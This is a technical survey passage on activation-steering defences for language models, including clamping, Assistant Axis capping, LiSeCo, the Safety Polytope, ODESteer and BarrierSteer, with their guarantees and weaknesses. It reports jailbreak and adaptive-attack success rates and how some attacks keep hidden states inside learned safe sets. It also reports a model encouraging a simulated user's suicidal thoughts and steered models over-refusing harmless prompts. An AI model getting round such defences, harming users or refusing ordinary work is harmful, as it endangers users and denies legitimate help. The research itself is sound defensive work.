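A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each entry of h. Clipping each entry separately gives the exact projection onto the box, because the coordinate axes are perpendicular and changing one entry does not affect the others.

Engineers used such boxes to protect networks against hardware faults before anyone tried to steer language models with them. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) introduced Ranger, which guards against faults such as a flipped bit that turns an ordinary number into an enormous one. Ranger profiles the network to find the normal range of values in each layer, then inserts clamps that enforce those ranges. It clamps the activation functions, the non-linear functions that layers apply to their outputs. Networks use these functions repeatedly, so clamping them stops an error from growing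 between layers. Ranger also clamps other selected layers, because the computations between two activation functions can still amplify a single fault. Tighter limits give more protection but reduce accuracy.

Boxes work well against hardware faults, which typically make a few numbers wildly wrong, but they restrict an attacker much less. Suppose h has 4,096 entries and each may range from −1 to 1. An attacker who shifts every entry by 0.1 may leave all of them in range, yet the vector moves by 0.1·√4096 = 6.4, more than three times the width of each entry's range. Separate limits also don't account for how the entries vary together, so a box contains many combinations that the network never produces in normal use.

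### Clamping the features of a sparse autoencoder

Single entries of h rarely correspond to a concept that a person would recognise. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that re-express h in a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given text. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defines them by two equations:

z = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc) and ĥ = z·W_dec + b_dec.

The encoder turns the hidden state into features z using a non-linear function σ, and the decoder reconstructs the hidden state from z. Researchers train the weights to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping z sparse. Each feature has a direction in activation space, given by its row of W_dec.

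To clamp a feature, one subtracts its current value from the target and adds the difference times the feature's direction to h. This resembles capping, but the guarantee is weaker because the edit reads the feature with one vector (from W_enc) and writes it with another (from W_dec). If their inner product is 0.7, the edit closes only 70% of the gap, as measured by re-encoding the edited state. The clamp hits its target exactly only if the inner product is 1. Other features change as well, since a dictionary with more directions than dimensions cannot have them all perpendicular. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that these side effects can be predicted before the edit, but that the predictors differ between models and dictionaries.

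*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, compared clamping a feature with adding a multiple of its direction. Clamping was worse on average, though it improved markedly from a model with 2 billion parameters to one with 9 billion. Oddly, small target values had much the same effect as large ones, bringing out the concept more and making the model follow its instructions less well, so the target could not be used to set the steering strength. *AxBench* also tested a one-sided version of clamping, analogous to activation capping, that acts only when the feature is below its target, and found no significant difference.

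*AxBench* concluded overall that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering, while *Steering LLMs?* argues the opposite. For a safety guarantee, though, the average score matters less than the mismatch between the directions used to read and write activations. A designer can avoid this mismatch by using a single unit vector for both.

### Capping along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, reports the largest test of a half-space constraint on language models. The aim was to keep chat models from slipping out of their default character, a helpful assistant, into other personas. To find a direction for this, the researchers had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles such as editor, jester and oracle. For each role they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses, and had another language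 model judge whether each response played the part. They then averaged the hidden states over the responses for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the mean of the role averages, so it points toward the assistant.

They set τ from 912,000 responses in which the models either answered as themselves or took on other identities. Of the four percentiles they tried (1st, 25th, 50th and 75th), the 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving ability. It was also close to the average value for default assistant responses. If ordinary responses scatter around that average, a good share of them must fall below the threshold. The cap then regularly corrects activations in normal use, unlike a safety filter that acts only when the state nears a dangerous region.

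Capping had useful effects only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 adjacent layers in Qwen, and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at different depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They did not report capping results for Gemma. The need to cap several layers is consistent with uncapped layers rebuilding the component that a cap has corrected. With the best blocks, roughly ten layers in Qwen and eight in Llama still run uncapped before the model computes its next-token scores.

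The safety test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Capping at every token cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Performance stayed about the same on IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8k (mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence), and some settings raised scores slightly. However, the researchers picked the best setting using these same evaluations, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

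Without any intervention, such prompts worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models. A 60% reduction would leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. In each remaining failure, the hidden states satisfied the constraint at all capped layers and positions, as the clamp algebraically guarantees, so the half-space contains states from which these models go on to write harmful text.

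A related experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave Qwen 2,750 opening turns, each with a role to play, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The position on the axis in the first turn correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the second (r between 0.39 and 0.52). States at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but farther away the rate also depended on the role. For example, an angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

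The exact direction also affects the outcome. The researchers repeated the capping with the first principal component of the role averages, the direction along which the roles differ most. At each model's middle layer, this component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, so the angle between them was less than about 45 degrees. Adding either direction to the hidden state had similar effects, but capping along the principal component reduced harmful responses less than capping along the Assistant Axis. When the boundaries of two half-spaces meet at such an angle, many states lie in one half-space but not the other.

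### What moves the model along the axis

The researchers studied how the position changes during a conversation by having other language models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Coding and writing mostly kept the tested models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it.

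They then converted 15,000 user messages into numerical representations of their meaning and used linear regression to predict the model's position in the reply that followed. The regression explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change in position since the previous reply. The model's position therefore depends mainly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. In one conversation, a prompt turned Qwen into a broker of inside information and moved it far from the assistant end, but a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back without any cap.

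This makes a barrier condition across turns a poor fit, because such a condition works best when the state moves gradually, and here a single message can move the model from deep inside the set to well outside it. The regressions don't rule out momentum in the models, because each simulated user reacted to the conversation so far, so the user's message also contains information about earlier turns.

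A cap inside the network avoids the problem at the capped layers, since it acts after the message has had its effect. The researchers replayed several troubling conversations, keeping the user messages the same but adding the cap. In one of the original conversations, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With the cap, Llama treated the messages as signs of serious distress and gently suggested contact with other people. These replays cannot show how a real user would have responded to the new replies.

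*Where is the Mind?* (2026) capped Qwen 3 32B only on the tokens that the model produced, during a conversation that had led the uncapped model to take on another persona. The model's tokens stayed near the assistant end of the axis, while the positions of the user's tokens were largely the same as without the cap. This suggests that on the user's tokens, the axis describes the user instead of the model's persona. If so, capping every token, as in the original experiments, also changes how the model represents the user.

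### The English threshold in other languages

The original calibration used English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis closely matched the published one (cosine similarity 0.964), so the smaller sample changed the axis little. Axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, whereas the axes for the other 30 languages had similarities to the English axis from 0.378 (Swahili) to 0.911 (Spanish), with a mean of 0.743.

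To see where the model's default state lies relative to the English cap, they projected the average default state in each language onto the English axis at each of layers 46 to 53, subtracted the English threshold, and averaged the differences. On average, the default state was above the threshold in English and below it in all 30 other languages. Languages with a smaller share of web pages tended to be further below it (rank correlation 0.831).

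An English cap would therefore edit the model's average default state in every other language, even when the model is behaving normally. The mathematical guarantee still holds, since the rule puts Swahili activations in the half-space as reliably as English ones. But in those other languages, the half-space can no longer be interpreted as the region of normal assistant behaviour. That interpretation is the fifth premise of an invariance proof, and it cannot be derived from the algebra of projections.

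Yoo and colleagues measured positions but did not run the cap, so it is unclear how much damage this would do. They did test ordinary additive steering on harmful requests in nine languages. Strong steering toward the assistant end lowered the share of requests that the model usefully helped with from 51.1% to 22.9%, and the language's own axis was not significantly better than the English one. Steering away from the assistant did more harm along a language's own axis than along the English one, by 2.1 percentage points on average.

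These differences are small, so the English direction seems to transfer better than the English threshold. Recalibrating τ for each language might fix much of the problem. Capping activations in languages with little training data might even help, since models are easier to jailbreak in those languages, but it could also distort ordinary answers. The measurements have weaknesses because a language model translated all the prompts, no native speaker checked the translations, and another language model judged the responses.

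### LiSeCo: a learned range with a closed-form edit

The Assistant Axis comes from averages, and its threshold from a percentile. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, obtain both from a trained classifier, so that the designer can state the constraint as a range of scores, such as a toxicity between 0 and 0.005. At each layer they train a linear probe, which multiplies h by a weight vector W and passes the result through an increasing function ν:

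score = ν(⟨W,h⟩).

The function ν is usually the logistic function, which makes the score a probability. The score lies between α_min and α_max exactly when ⟨W,h⟩ lies between ν⁻¹(α_min) and ν⁻¹(α_max). The safe set is therefore the slab between two parallel hyperplanes, or a half-space if only one limit applies.

Their theorem gives the shortest edit that brings h into this set. If the score is too high, the edit is

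u = (ν⁻¹(α_max) − ⟨W,h⟩)·W / ‖W‖².

If the score is too low, α_min replaces α_max, and if it is already in range, u = 0. This is activation capping with v = W/‖W‖ and the threshold divided by ‖W‖, so the same proof applies. For example, suppose ⟨W,h⟩ = 2, which gives a toxicity score of 0.88, and the limit is 0.005. Since ν⁻¹(0.005) is about −5.29, the edit lowers ⟨W,h⟩ by 7.29. Implementers should use the formula in the main text, because the appendix prints ν instead of ν⁻¹. With that misprint, the edited state in this example would still score about 0.62.

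Cheng and Amo Alonso began with the harder problem of finding the smallest total edit over all controlled layers, taking into account how each edit affects later layers. They solve the problem separately at each layer because the layers are too non-linear for an exact solution. The combined edit may be larger than necessary, but the constraint still holds at every controlled layer. The method needs no gradients while the model runs, and it edits the state of the token the model is generating.

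The experiments tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, with three goals: less toxic text, less negative text, and a switch from English to Spanish. In the middle layers, the probes were correct about 90% of the time on toxicity, more than 80% on sentiment, and nearly always on language. Accuracy was at least 75% across most layers. After the edits, the probe scores lay in the chosen range for every model and task. This confirms that the code works as the theorem guarantees, but the result was almost certain in advance because the same probes defined the edits and measured their effect.

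The outputs are a better test because separate classifiers scored the text. As Cheng and Amo Alonso lowered the permitted score, the share of toxic, negative or English text fell steadily, though the relation was far from exact. Even extreme limits did not remove all toxicity or negativity, and the share covered the full range from 0 to 1 only in the language task. The text remained about as fluent as without steering, which fits a method that leaves safe states alone and otherwise makes the smallest edit.

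Cheng and Amo Alonso also prove that control of the activations would carry over to the output if the probe's score at a layer equaled, at every point of activation space, the score that the text receives after all the remaining layers have run. This requirement is very strong because, however complicated the later layers are, the attribute could depend on h only through a single weighted sum of its entries. The probe's accuracy on a sample of ordinary text cannot establish this, and the edits move h to points that ordinary text may never produce. They acknowledge that the assumption rarely holds in practice.

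An experiment on the choice of layers shows how much the condition can fail. In the language task, the average probability that Llama's output was Spanish was 0.78 when only a middle layer was controlled, 0.99 when every layer from the eighth onward was controlled, and 0.40 when only the last layer was controlled. No later layer could have undone the last-layer edit, so the probe's direction there probably helps to recognise the language without having much influence on it. Controlling all layers also gave 0.99 but made Llama's text less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model, rose from 11.0 to 21.5.

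The probes also had to work on text unlike their training data, which came from news, travel guides and books. The table gives the average probability of Spanish output that Cheng and Amo Alonso measured for different kinds of English prompt.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
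| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral continued to perform well, but Gemma's performance deteriorated badly. Gemma often mistakenly produced text in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. The edits always put the controlled states on the Spanish side of the boundary, but the probe had learned that boundary only from English and Spanish sentences, so it had not been trained to separate Spanish from Portuguese. A single flat boundary can also divide activation space into only two parts.

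## Steering with learned polytopes and nonlinear barriers

To clamp activations along one direction, a designer has to name the property that the direction measures, such as toxicity or closeness to the assistant persona. Harmful text has no single property of this kind. For example, instructions for a burglary and a forged news story have little in common, and nobody can specify by hand the region of activation space that excludes both. A designer can instead learn the region from examples labelled safe or unsafe.

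This makes the guarantee depend more on the fifth premise, that the set represents what its designer intends. An invariance proof covers every state in the set, but researchers have labeled only the states they sampled. Elsewhere, the training procedure determines the boundary, and an attacker can search those regions.

### The Safety Polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn a safe set shaped as a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. The idea comes from earlier work on learning constraints from demonstrations. If all constraints are linear, any weighted average of safe examples is also safe, so the convex hull of the safe examples contains nothing unsafe. But the time needed to compute a convex hull grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes it infeasible for activations with 4,096 dimensions. Chen and colleagues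 instead train a classifier whose safe side is a polytope. This loses the guarantee that the set contains only safe states, because a trained boundary can extend outside the hull and enclose unsafe ones.

Their method, SaP for short, starts with a model's responses to attack prompts. For every token of a response, the hidden state at layer 20 becomes a training example with the response's label. A "concept encoder" converts h into 16,384 features f(h) by applying a learned linear layer and setting negative entries to zero. In feature space, SaP learns K planes, each with a normal vector w_k and a threshold c_k. In barrier notation,

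b_k(h) = c_k − w_k·f(h),

and a state is safe if b_k(h) ≥ 0 for every k. The main terms of the training loss are

- for a safe state: Σ_k max(0, m − b_k(h))
- for an unsafe state: max(0, m + b_j(h)).

Safe states should be on the right side of every plane by a margin m, while an unsafe state only has to violate one plane, j, by that margin. Plane j is usually the one the state violates most, but some examples are randomly reassigned to spread them over more planes.

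The planes are flat in feature space, but setting negative entries to zero bends them in the space of hidden states, where the safe set need not be convex. On Ministral-8B, Chen and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 1.7% with the encoder and 51.5% without it. The encoder made little difference on Qwen2-1.5B.

When the model runs, if the state at layer 20 is unsafe, SaP searches for the nearest safe one, measuring distance by the sum of the absolute changes. The encoder means the planes are not flat in h, so this is harder than a joint projection onto half-spaces. SaP therefore replaces the constraints with penalties and takes 100 gradient steps. The search can settle on a state that is still unsafe if moving further would increase the distance penalty more than it would reduce the violation penalty. The penalty formula also rewards depth inside the set, with a different weight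 for each model. On Qwen2-1.5B this weight is 5,000, compared with 10 for violations, so a little more depth behind one plane can outweigh a much larger violation of another.

Chen and colleagues trained SaP on the three attack methods that worked best against each model and tested it on nine. Average attack success fell from 12.92% to 0.26% for Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% for Ministral-8B, and from 27.57% to 11.81% for Qwen2-1.5B. MMLU scores barely changed. Qwen's remaining average comes mostly from one adaptive attack that still succeeded every time; the other eight succeeded less than 1.5% of the time. The adaptive attack's success rate fell from 60% to 2% on Llama and from 100% to 14% on Ministral.

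A variant that outputs "Sorry" in place of the current token whenever the polytope flags a state as unsafe, instead of steering the state, helps explain the failure on Qwen. The adaptive attack still succeeded 90% of the time, so most of the successful prompts probably kept the hidden states inside the learned set, where even perfect steering would not have changed them. On Ministral, the same variant stopped the adaptive attack completely but cut MMLU from 63.4% to 28.5%, which suggests that the learned set excludes many states that occur during ordinary exam questions. Steering left MMLU at 63.3%, so its edits to those states barely affected accuracy. Under many attacks, though, steering made Ministral's output incoherent, which may account for some of the reduction in harmful answers.

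A more accurate classifier did not steer better. Chen and colleagues trained a conventional neural network of the same size, and it classified more test states correctly on all three models (97.28% against 91.24% on Llama, for example). But steering with it on Llama only reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply, from 30% to 27.10%, whereas SaP reduced it to 0.40%. On Ministral, steering with the conventional network raised the success rate of another attack, AutoPrompt, from 48.3% to 74.3%. Accuracy is measured at states that the model produced by itself, but steering depends on the classifier's gradient and on what the model does at the edited states, which have no labels.

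### How many planes, and whether they should be flat

SaP's defence stopped improving at 20 to 30 planes, and many of the planes were rarely used. To study how many planes are needed, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 categories of harm in BeaverTails, a set of labelled questions and answers. With randomly initialised planes on Qwen2-1.5B, the best number ranged from 5 to 25, and extra planes often duplicated existing ones. They then replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder and used clusters of unsafe examples to place the initial planes. On Qwen3.5-9B, two planes worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies from about 95% to 99%.

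Two planes for each of 14 categories make 28, about as many as SaP uses in total, and the combined classifier that Uehara and colleagues trained for all categories has 36. So each kind of harm has a simple boundary in suitable features, but the safe set as a whole still has about as many sides as SaP's.

Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing each plane with a cone, defined by an apex, an axis and an opening angle. A state is unsafe if its features lie inside a cone. In the combined classifier, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and planes 94.0%. They attribute the planes' lower accuracy to scaling, because they normalised the directions for the cones but not for the planes. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of shape. During training, nine of the 36 cones opened until the angle between axis and surface was 90 degrees, which made them half-spaces. Cylinders reached 95.0%, but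 27 of the 36 shrank to a radius of zero, so only their flat ends still separated safe states from unsafe ones.

Cones would also be harder to enforce. The safe set lies outside them, so it is not convex, and a state on a cone's axis has a ring of equally near safe points. Uehara and colleagues did not test steering or adversarial attacks. Accuracy predicted steering poorly in SaP's experiments, so the extra 1.6 points are weak evidence of how well cones would work as constraints.

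### ODESteer: following the gradient of a density ratio

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, derive the barrier from probabilities. Let p₊ be the density of hidden states from wanted examples, such as truthful answers, and p₋ the density of states from unwanted ones. The barrier is

b(h) = log(p₊(h) / p₋(h)),

which is positive where wanted states are denser. A common steering method is a special case. Suppose both densities are Gaussian with the identity matrix as covariance, centred on μ₊ and μ₋. Then

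b(h) = ½‖h − μ₋‖² − ½‖h − μ₊‖² = (μ₊ − μ₋)·h + constant.

The gradient is the difference between the averages everywhere, and the safe set is a half-space.

To allow a curved boundary, Zhao and colleagues scale h to length 1 and compute 8,000 random features that approximate a quadratic function of its entries. They fit a logistic regression to these features, and its log-odds, adjusted for the number of examples in each group, estimate b. The edit then follows the differential equation

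dh/dt = ∇b(h) / ‖∇b(h)‖

for a fixed time T, while the network's own computation is paused. The speed is always 1, so T is also the length of the path. It is between 4 and 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 20 and 23 for Falcon-7B. In practice, ten Euler steps approximate the path.

Along the exact path, db/dt = ‖∇b(h)‖, which is never negative. This is the strict condition of a barrier certificate, so the edit cannot move a state out of the set. Zhao and colleagues also claim that every trajectory eventually enters the set. This requires db/dt to be positive everywhere, but they argue only that it is positive almost everywhere. The gradient is zero at a peak of b, and if b is negative there, nearby states climb toward the peak and never reach the set. In a test on 100 unwanted activations, b rose along every path, but this does not rule out such peaks. The edit also stops at time T whether or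 not b has reached zero.

Unlike a safety filter, which leaves safe states unchanged, ODESteer moves the state of every generated token along a path of length T, even if the state is already deep inside the set. The side effects were still modest. On Llama-3.1-8B, generation slowed from 114.8 to 106.8 tokens per second, and the MMLU score fell from 61.8% to 60.9%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 45.0% to 63.2%, while the best of eight other steering methods reached 57.0%. Average toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.226 to 0.116.

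An ablation separates the contribution of the curved barrier from that of the differential equation. The table gives the combined TruthfulQA score.

| Steering | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 39.3 | 45.0 |
| Flat barrier | 34.7 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Curved barrier, one step | 40.8 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Curved barrier, ten steps | 42.2 | 59.9 | 63.2 |

A single step gives most of the improvement over the flat barrier. The invariance argument applies to the continuous path, which one long step doesn't follow. Following that path more closely, which supports the guarantee, adds only one or two points. Zhao and colleagues did not test ODESteer against adversarial attacks.

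### Training the barriers of BarrierSteer

BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues' method, has the same purpose as SaP, but its barriers are neural networks and it corrects the state with a safety filter. The training data come from HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful behaviours for testing models, 320 of which were available for training. Nine attack methods turned these behaviours into prompts, and a separate classifier labelled each response as safe or unsafe. As in SaP, every token's hidden state at layer 20 gets the label of the whole response.

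This produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model, but they provide less evidence than their number suggests, because states from one response share a label and much of their context. The share of unsafe states also varied between models. It was 3.6% for Llama2-7B and 54% for Ministral-8B.

Each hidden state inherits the label of its whole response, so when a harmful answer opens with a harmless sentence, the states for that sentence still count as unsafe. Tran and colleagues justify this by noting that a hidden state reflects the prompt and all the text so far. With these labels, the barrier learns to recognise states from harmful responses, including states that occur before any harm appears in the text. This makes early correction possible, but some labels will be wrong for the text written up to that point.

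The default version has four barriers, b₁ to b₄, each a network with five layers. On Qwen2-1.5B they have 23.6 million parameters altogether, slightly fewer than SaP's 25.7 million. The loss is L_safe + λ·L_unsafe, with

- L_safe = the sum of max(0, −b_k(h)) over all safe states and all k
- L_unsafe = the sum of max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε) over all unsafe states.

Suppose the four barriers have the values 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 at some state, and the margin ε is 0.1. If the state is labelled safe, the negative value adds 0.2 to the loss. If it is labelled unsafe, the loss is zero because the smallest value is below −0.1.

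Neither loss term depends on how hidden states move, so training produces a classifier. Because the editor can move h in any direction, this classifier can serve as a control barrier function, provided that the gradient of b does not vanish outside the set. The loss does not ensure this, since an unsafe state that has cleared the margin no longer affects training.

### The correction and its theorem

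At each token t, BarrierSteer evaluates the barriers at the new hidden state h_t. If all of them are non-negative, the state passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the method treats the change since the previous token as the planned velocity and solves the quadratic program

minimise ‖u − (h_t − h_(t−1))‖² subject to ∇b_k(h_t)·u ≥ −α·b_k(h_t) for every k.

The state h_(t−1) + u then replaces h_t, and the remaining layers compute from it.

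The correction begins only outside the set, where b is negative and a larger α requires a faster return. Suppose b(h) = 1 − h on a line, the previous state is 0.5, the new state is 1.5 and α = 0.1. The planned velocity is 1, and b(1.5) = −0.5. The condition becomes −u ≥ 0.05, so the corrected velocity is u = −0.05 and the edited state is 0.45. The edit has length 1.05, of which 1 cancels the outward move and 0.05 comes from α, so even a very small α can lead to a large edit. If the previous state was also unsafe, the edited state may be unsafe too, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one step may not reach the set.

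Solving the program with all four barriers takes 33.77 milliseconds per steered token. The default version merges the barriers into a single smooth function B, which never exceeds the smallest b_k, and then uses the explicit solution for one constraint. The formula in the appendix has positive parts where the derivation needs negative ones, so as printed it makes no correction when a single constraint is violated.

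Theorem 1 concerns the set C_B of states with B(h) ≥ 0. It makes two local assumptions: the barriers are continuously differentiable, and over one step the hidden state moves smoothly and approximately as the difference h_t − h_(t−1) indicates. Its conclusions are that

- the control satisfies ∇B(h)·u + α·B(h) ≥ 0
- C_B is locally forward-invariant
- outside C_B, the violation shrinks at least by the factor e^(−α) in one step.

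The inequality holds by construction wherever the gradient is non-zero, because the filter solves for it. The other conclusions follow from the comparison argument, which needs the inequality to hold throughout the step, but the filter checks it at only one point. The argument relies on the assumption about motion to cover the rest of the step, even though a velocity has no literal meaning between two tokens. The theorem also covers only one step, so it does not limit where the new hidden state lies when the network computes it at the next token.

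Even taken at face value, the theorem guarantees only slow progress. With α = 0.01, the violation shrinks by 1% per step, so halving it would take 69 steps. The corrections worked far better in the experiments, which the theorem cannot explain. Tran and colleagues also state in the abstract of *BarrierSteer* that the guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property.

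### Static and adaptive attacks

Tran and colleagues tested on the 80 held-out HarmBench behaviours, using the same nine static attacks that had generated the training data. They also ran an adaptive attack, which was not used in training and optimised its prompts against the model while steering was active. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over several training runs for SaP and BarrierSteer.

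| Model | Static: no defence | Static: SaP | Static: BarrierSteer | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: SaP | Adaptive: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 70.00 | 67.33 | 53.00 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 | 74.00 | 70.00 | 19.60 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 | 72.00 | 76.00 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 | 62.00 | 63.33 | 24.80 |

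BarrierSteer nearly eliminated successful static attacks on all four models. Its results against the adaptive attack ranged from excellent on Llama to poor on Gemma, where no static attack had succeeded. The adaptive attack's success rate on Gemma fell from 70% to 53%, but even this drop is doubtful, because the standard deviation between runs was 23 points and the rate was between 64% and 73% at the six other values of α that Tran and colleagues tried. Directional ablation, which removes the component of h along one direction, lowered the rate to 32% but greatly reduced mathematical ability.

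On Ministral, the success rate of AutoDAN, one of the static attacks, had a mean of 6.50% and a standard deviation of 14.53 over five runs. Five non-negative numbers can have this mean and standard deviation only if one is 32.5 and the other four are zero. Four of the trained barrier sets therefore blocked AutoDAN completely and the fifth let through about a third of its prompts, although Theorem 1 applies equally to all five.

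SaP did much worse here than in its own evaluation, where the adaptive attack succeeded only 14% of the time on Ministral and 2% on Llama. Tran and colleagues point to their stricter train-test split as an explanation, since some earlier results include test behaviours that also appeared in training. If that is the main reason, testing on behaviours seen in training can make a learned safe set look much more reliable than it is.

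Tran and colleagues tested on Gemma whether BarrierSteer's advantage comes from detecting unsafe states or from how it corrects them. They kept its barriers as the detector but replaced its correction with simpler edits. Static attack success was 18.17% with a fixed added vector, 12.50% with directional ablation, and 0.00% with BarrierSteer's full correction, so the direction and size of the edit matter a great deal.

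### The price of a stronger correction

Most side effects in the main results were small. The next table compares each model with and without BarrierSteer. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark that the model refuses, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.00 → 32.00 | 71.86 → 71.87 | 74.22 → 73.65 |
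| Ministral-8B | 20.40 → 20.96 | 64.73 → 63.07 | 64.22 → 62.55 |
| Llama2-7B | 41.60 → 43.36 | 46.47 → 46.56 | 20.92 → 20.94 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.60 → 29.44 | 55.69 → 55.65 | 24.94 → 12.95 |

The exception is Qwen's score in mathematics, which fell by almost half. The score was nearly the same with SaP (12.63%), a fixed added vector (12.43%) and directional ablation (13.12%), and reducing α to 0.001 did not restore it. The cause is more likely to be something these methods share, perhaps the way they intervene at layer 20, than the barriers.

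The results also depend on choosing α separately for each model. Tran and colleagues write that they used α = 0.01, but their full set of measurements shows that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama come from α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more than without any defence, and 61.33% of the time on Ministral. At 0.1, Qwen refused 60.13% of harmless prompts, so that value would not work for every model either.

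Small increases in α can severely degrade performance. When α rose from 0.1 to 0.2 on Ministral, GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.55% to 10.29%, and over-refusal rose from 20.96% to 68.27%. On Qwen, α = 1 reduced adaptive attack success to 2.67%, but MMLU fell from 55.69% to 37.80% and the model refused 76.93% of harmless prompts. Much of the robustness at such settings may come from a general tendency to refuse.

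BarrierSteer adds little computing time. On Qwen2-1.5B, its default correction took 2.40 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 190.67 for SaP. SaP still took 139.97 milliseconds when Tran and colleagues cut its gradient descent search from 100 steps to one, so most of the gap must come from other parts of the SaP implementation. Generating a full set of test answers took 35.27 seconds without steering, 39.44 with BarrierSteer and 102.05 with SaP.

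### Neural barriers compared with flat ones

Tran and colleagues compared neural and linear barriers on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful prompts in 14 risk categories. They trained one barrier per category for Qwen2-1.5B, using 320 prompts for training and 80 for testing in each. Without steering, 22.77% of responses to the test prompts were harmful. A single neural barrier, trained on only one category, reduced this rate across all 14 categories to 4.74% on average. The barrier for copyright violations alone reduced it to 5.71%.

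Merging all 14 barriers lowered the harmful rate to 0.86% with neural barriers and 2.89% with linear ones. When the quadratic program enforced the 14 constraints separately, the rates were 1.82% and 8.87%. Even the merged linear barriers removed most of the harmful responses. All these tests used α = 1, the setting at which the HarmBench barriers made Qwen refuse most harmless prompts. Tran and colleagues did not report over-refusal or general ability for these tests, so some of the low rates, and the surprising breadth of the copyright barrier, may reflect refusals of almost everything.

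This result seems to conflict with the experiments of Chen and colleagues, whose conventional neural classifier mostly steered worse than SaP's planes. But SaP's encoder bends those planes in the space of hidden states, and without it they offered Ministral little protection. Both experiments, along with the ablation of ODESteer, suggest that planes drawn directly in activation space are too simple. The experiments favor different replacements, but they can't show which is better because the methods differ in their training losses as well as their steering rules. A curved boundary also makes the effect of an edit harder to calculate. A flat barrier has the same gradient everywhere, so a designer can compute exactly where an edit will land relative to the boundary, whereas the gradient of a curved barrier at the starting point gives only an approximation.

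## Errors from finite steps and merged constraints

A barrier condition limits how fast b may fall at one instant. An activation editor turns the permitted velocity into a single finite step, and the gradient of a curved barrier changes during that step. An edit can therefore satisfy the condition and still put the hidden state outside the safe set. Methods with several barriers often merge them into one function, which changes the safe set.

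### A permitted velocity that leads outside

A made-up example in two dimensions shows the first problem. The safe set is the disc of radius 1, with b(h) = 1 − ‖h‖². The state is h = (0.9, 0), the planned step is (0.3, 0.5), and both α and the step length are 1. At h, b = 0.19 and ∇b = (−1.8, 0), so the barrier condition is

−1.8·u₁ ≥ −0.19, or u₁ ≤ 0.1056.

The safety filter lowers the first entry to this limit, leaves the second unchanged, and returns u = (0.1056, 0.5). The new state is (1.0056, 0.5), where b = −0.26.

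For this barrier, b(h + u) is exactly b(h) + ∇b(h)·u − ‖u‖². The first two terms cancel because the condition with α = 1 allows ∇b(h)·u to be as low as −b(h). The last term is −0.26, of which −0.25 comes from the second entry of u. The condition does not constrain that entry because it is perpendicular to the gradient. Even with α lowered to 0.1, b is −0.08 at the new state.

The same calculation gives a bound for any smooth barrier. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient changes with distance, and let s be the step length. Then

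b(h + s·u) ≥ b(h) + s·∇b(h)·u − ½·L·s²·‖u‖².

If u satisfies the barrier condition, it follows that

b(h + s·u) ≥ (1 − αs)·b(h) − ½·L·s²·‖u‖².

The first term is the theory's guarantee, and the second is the error from the finite step. A flat barrier has L = 0, so the finite step adds no error, provided αs is at most 1.

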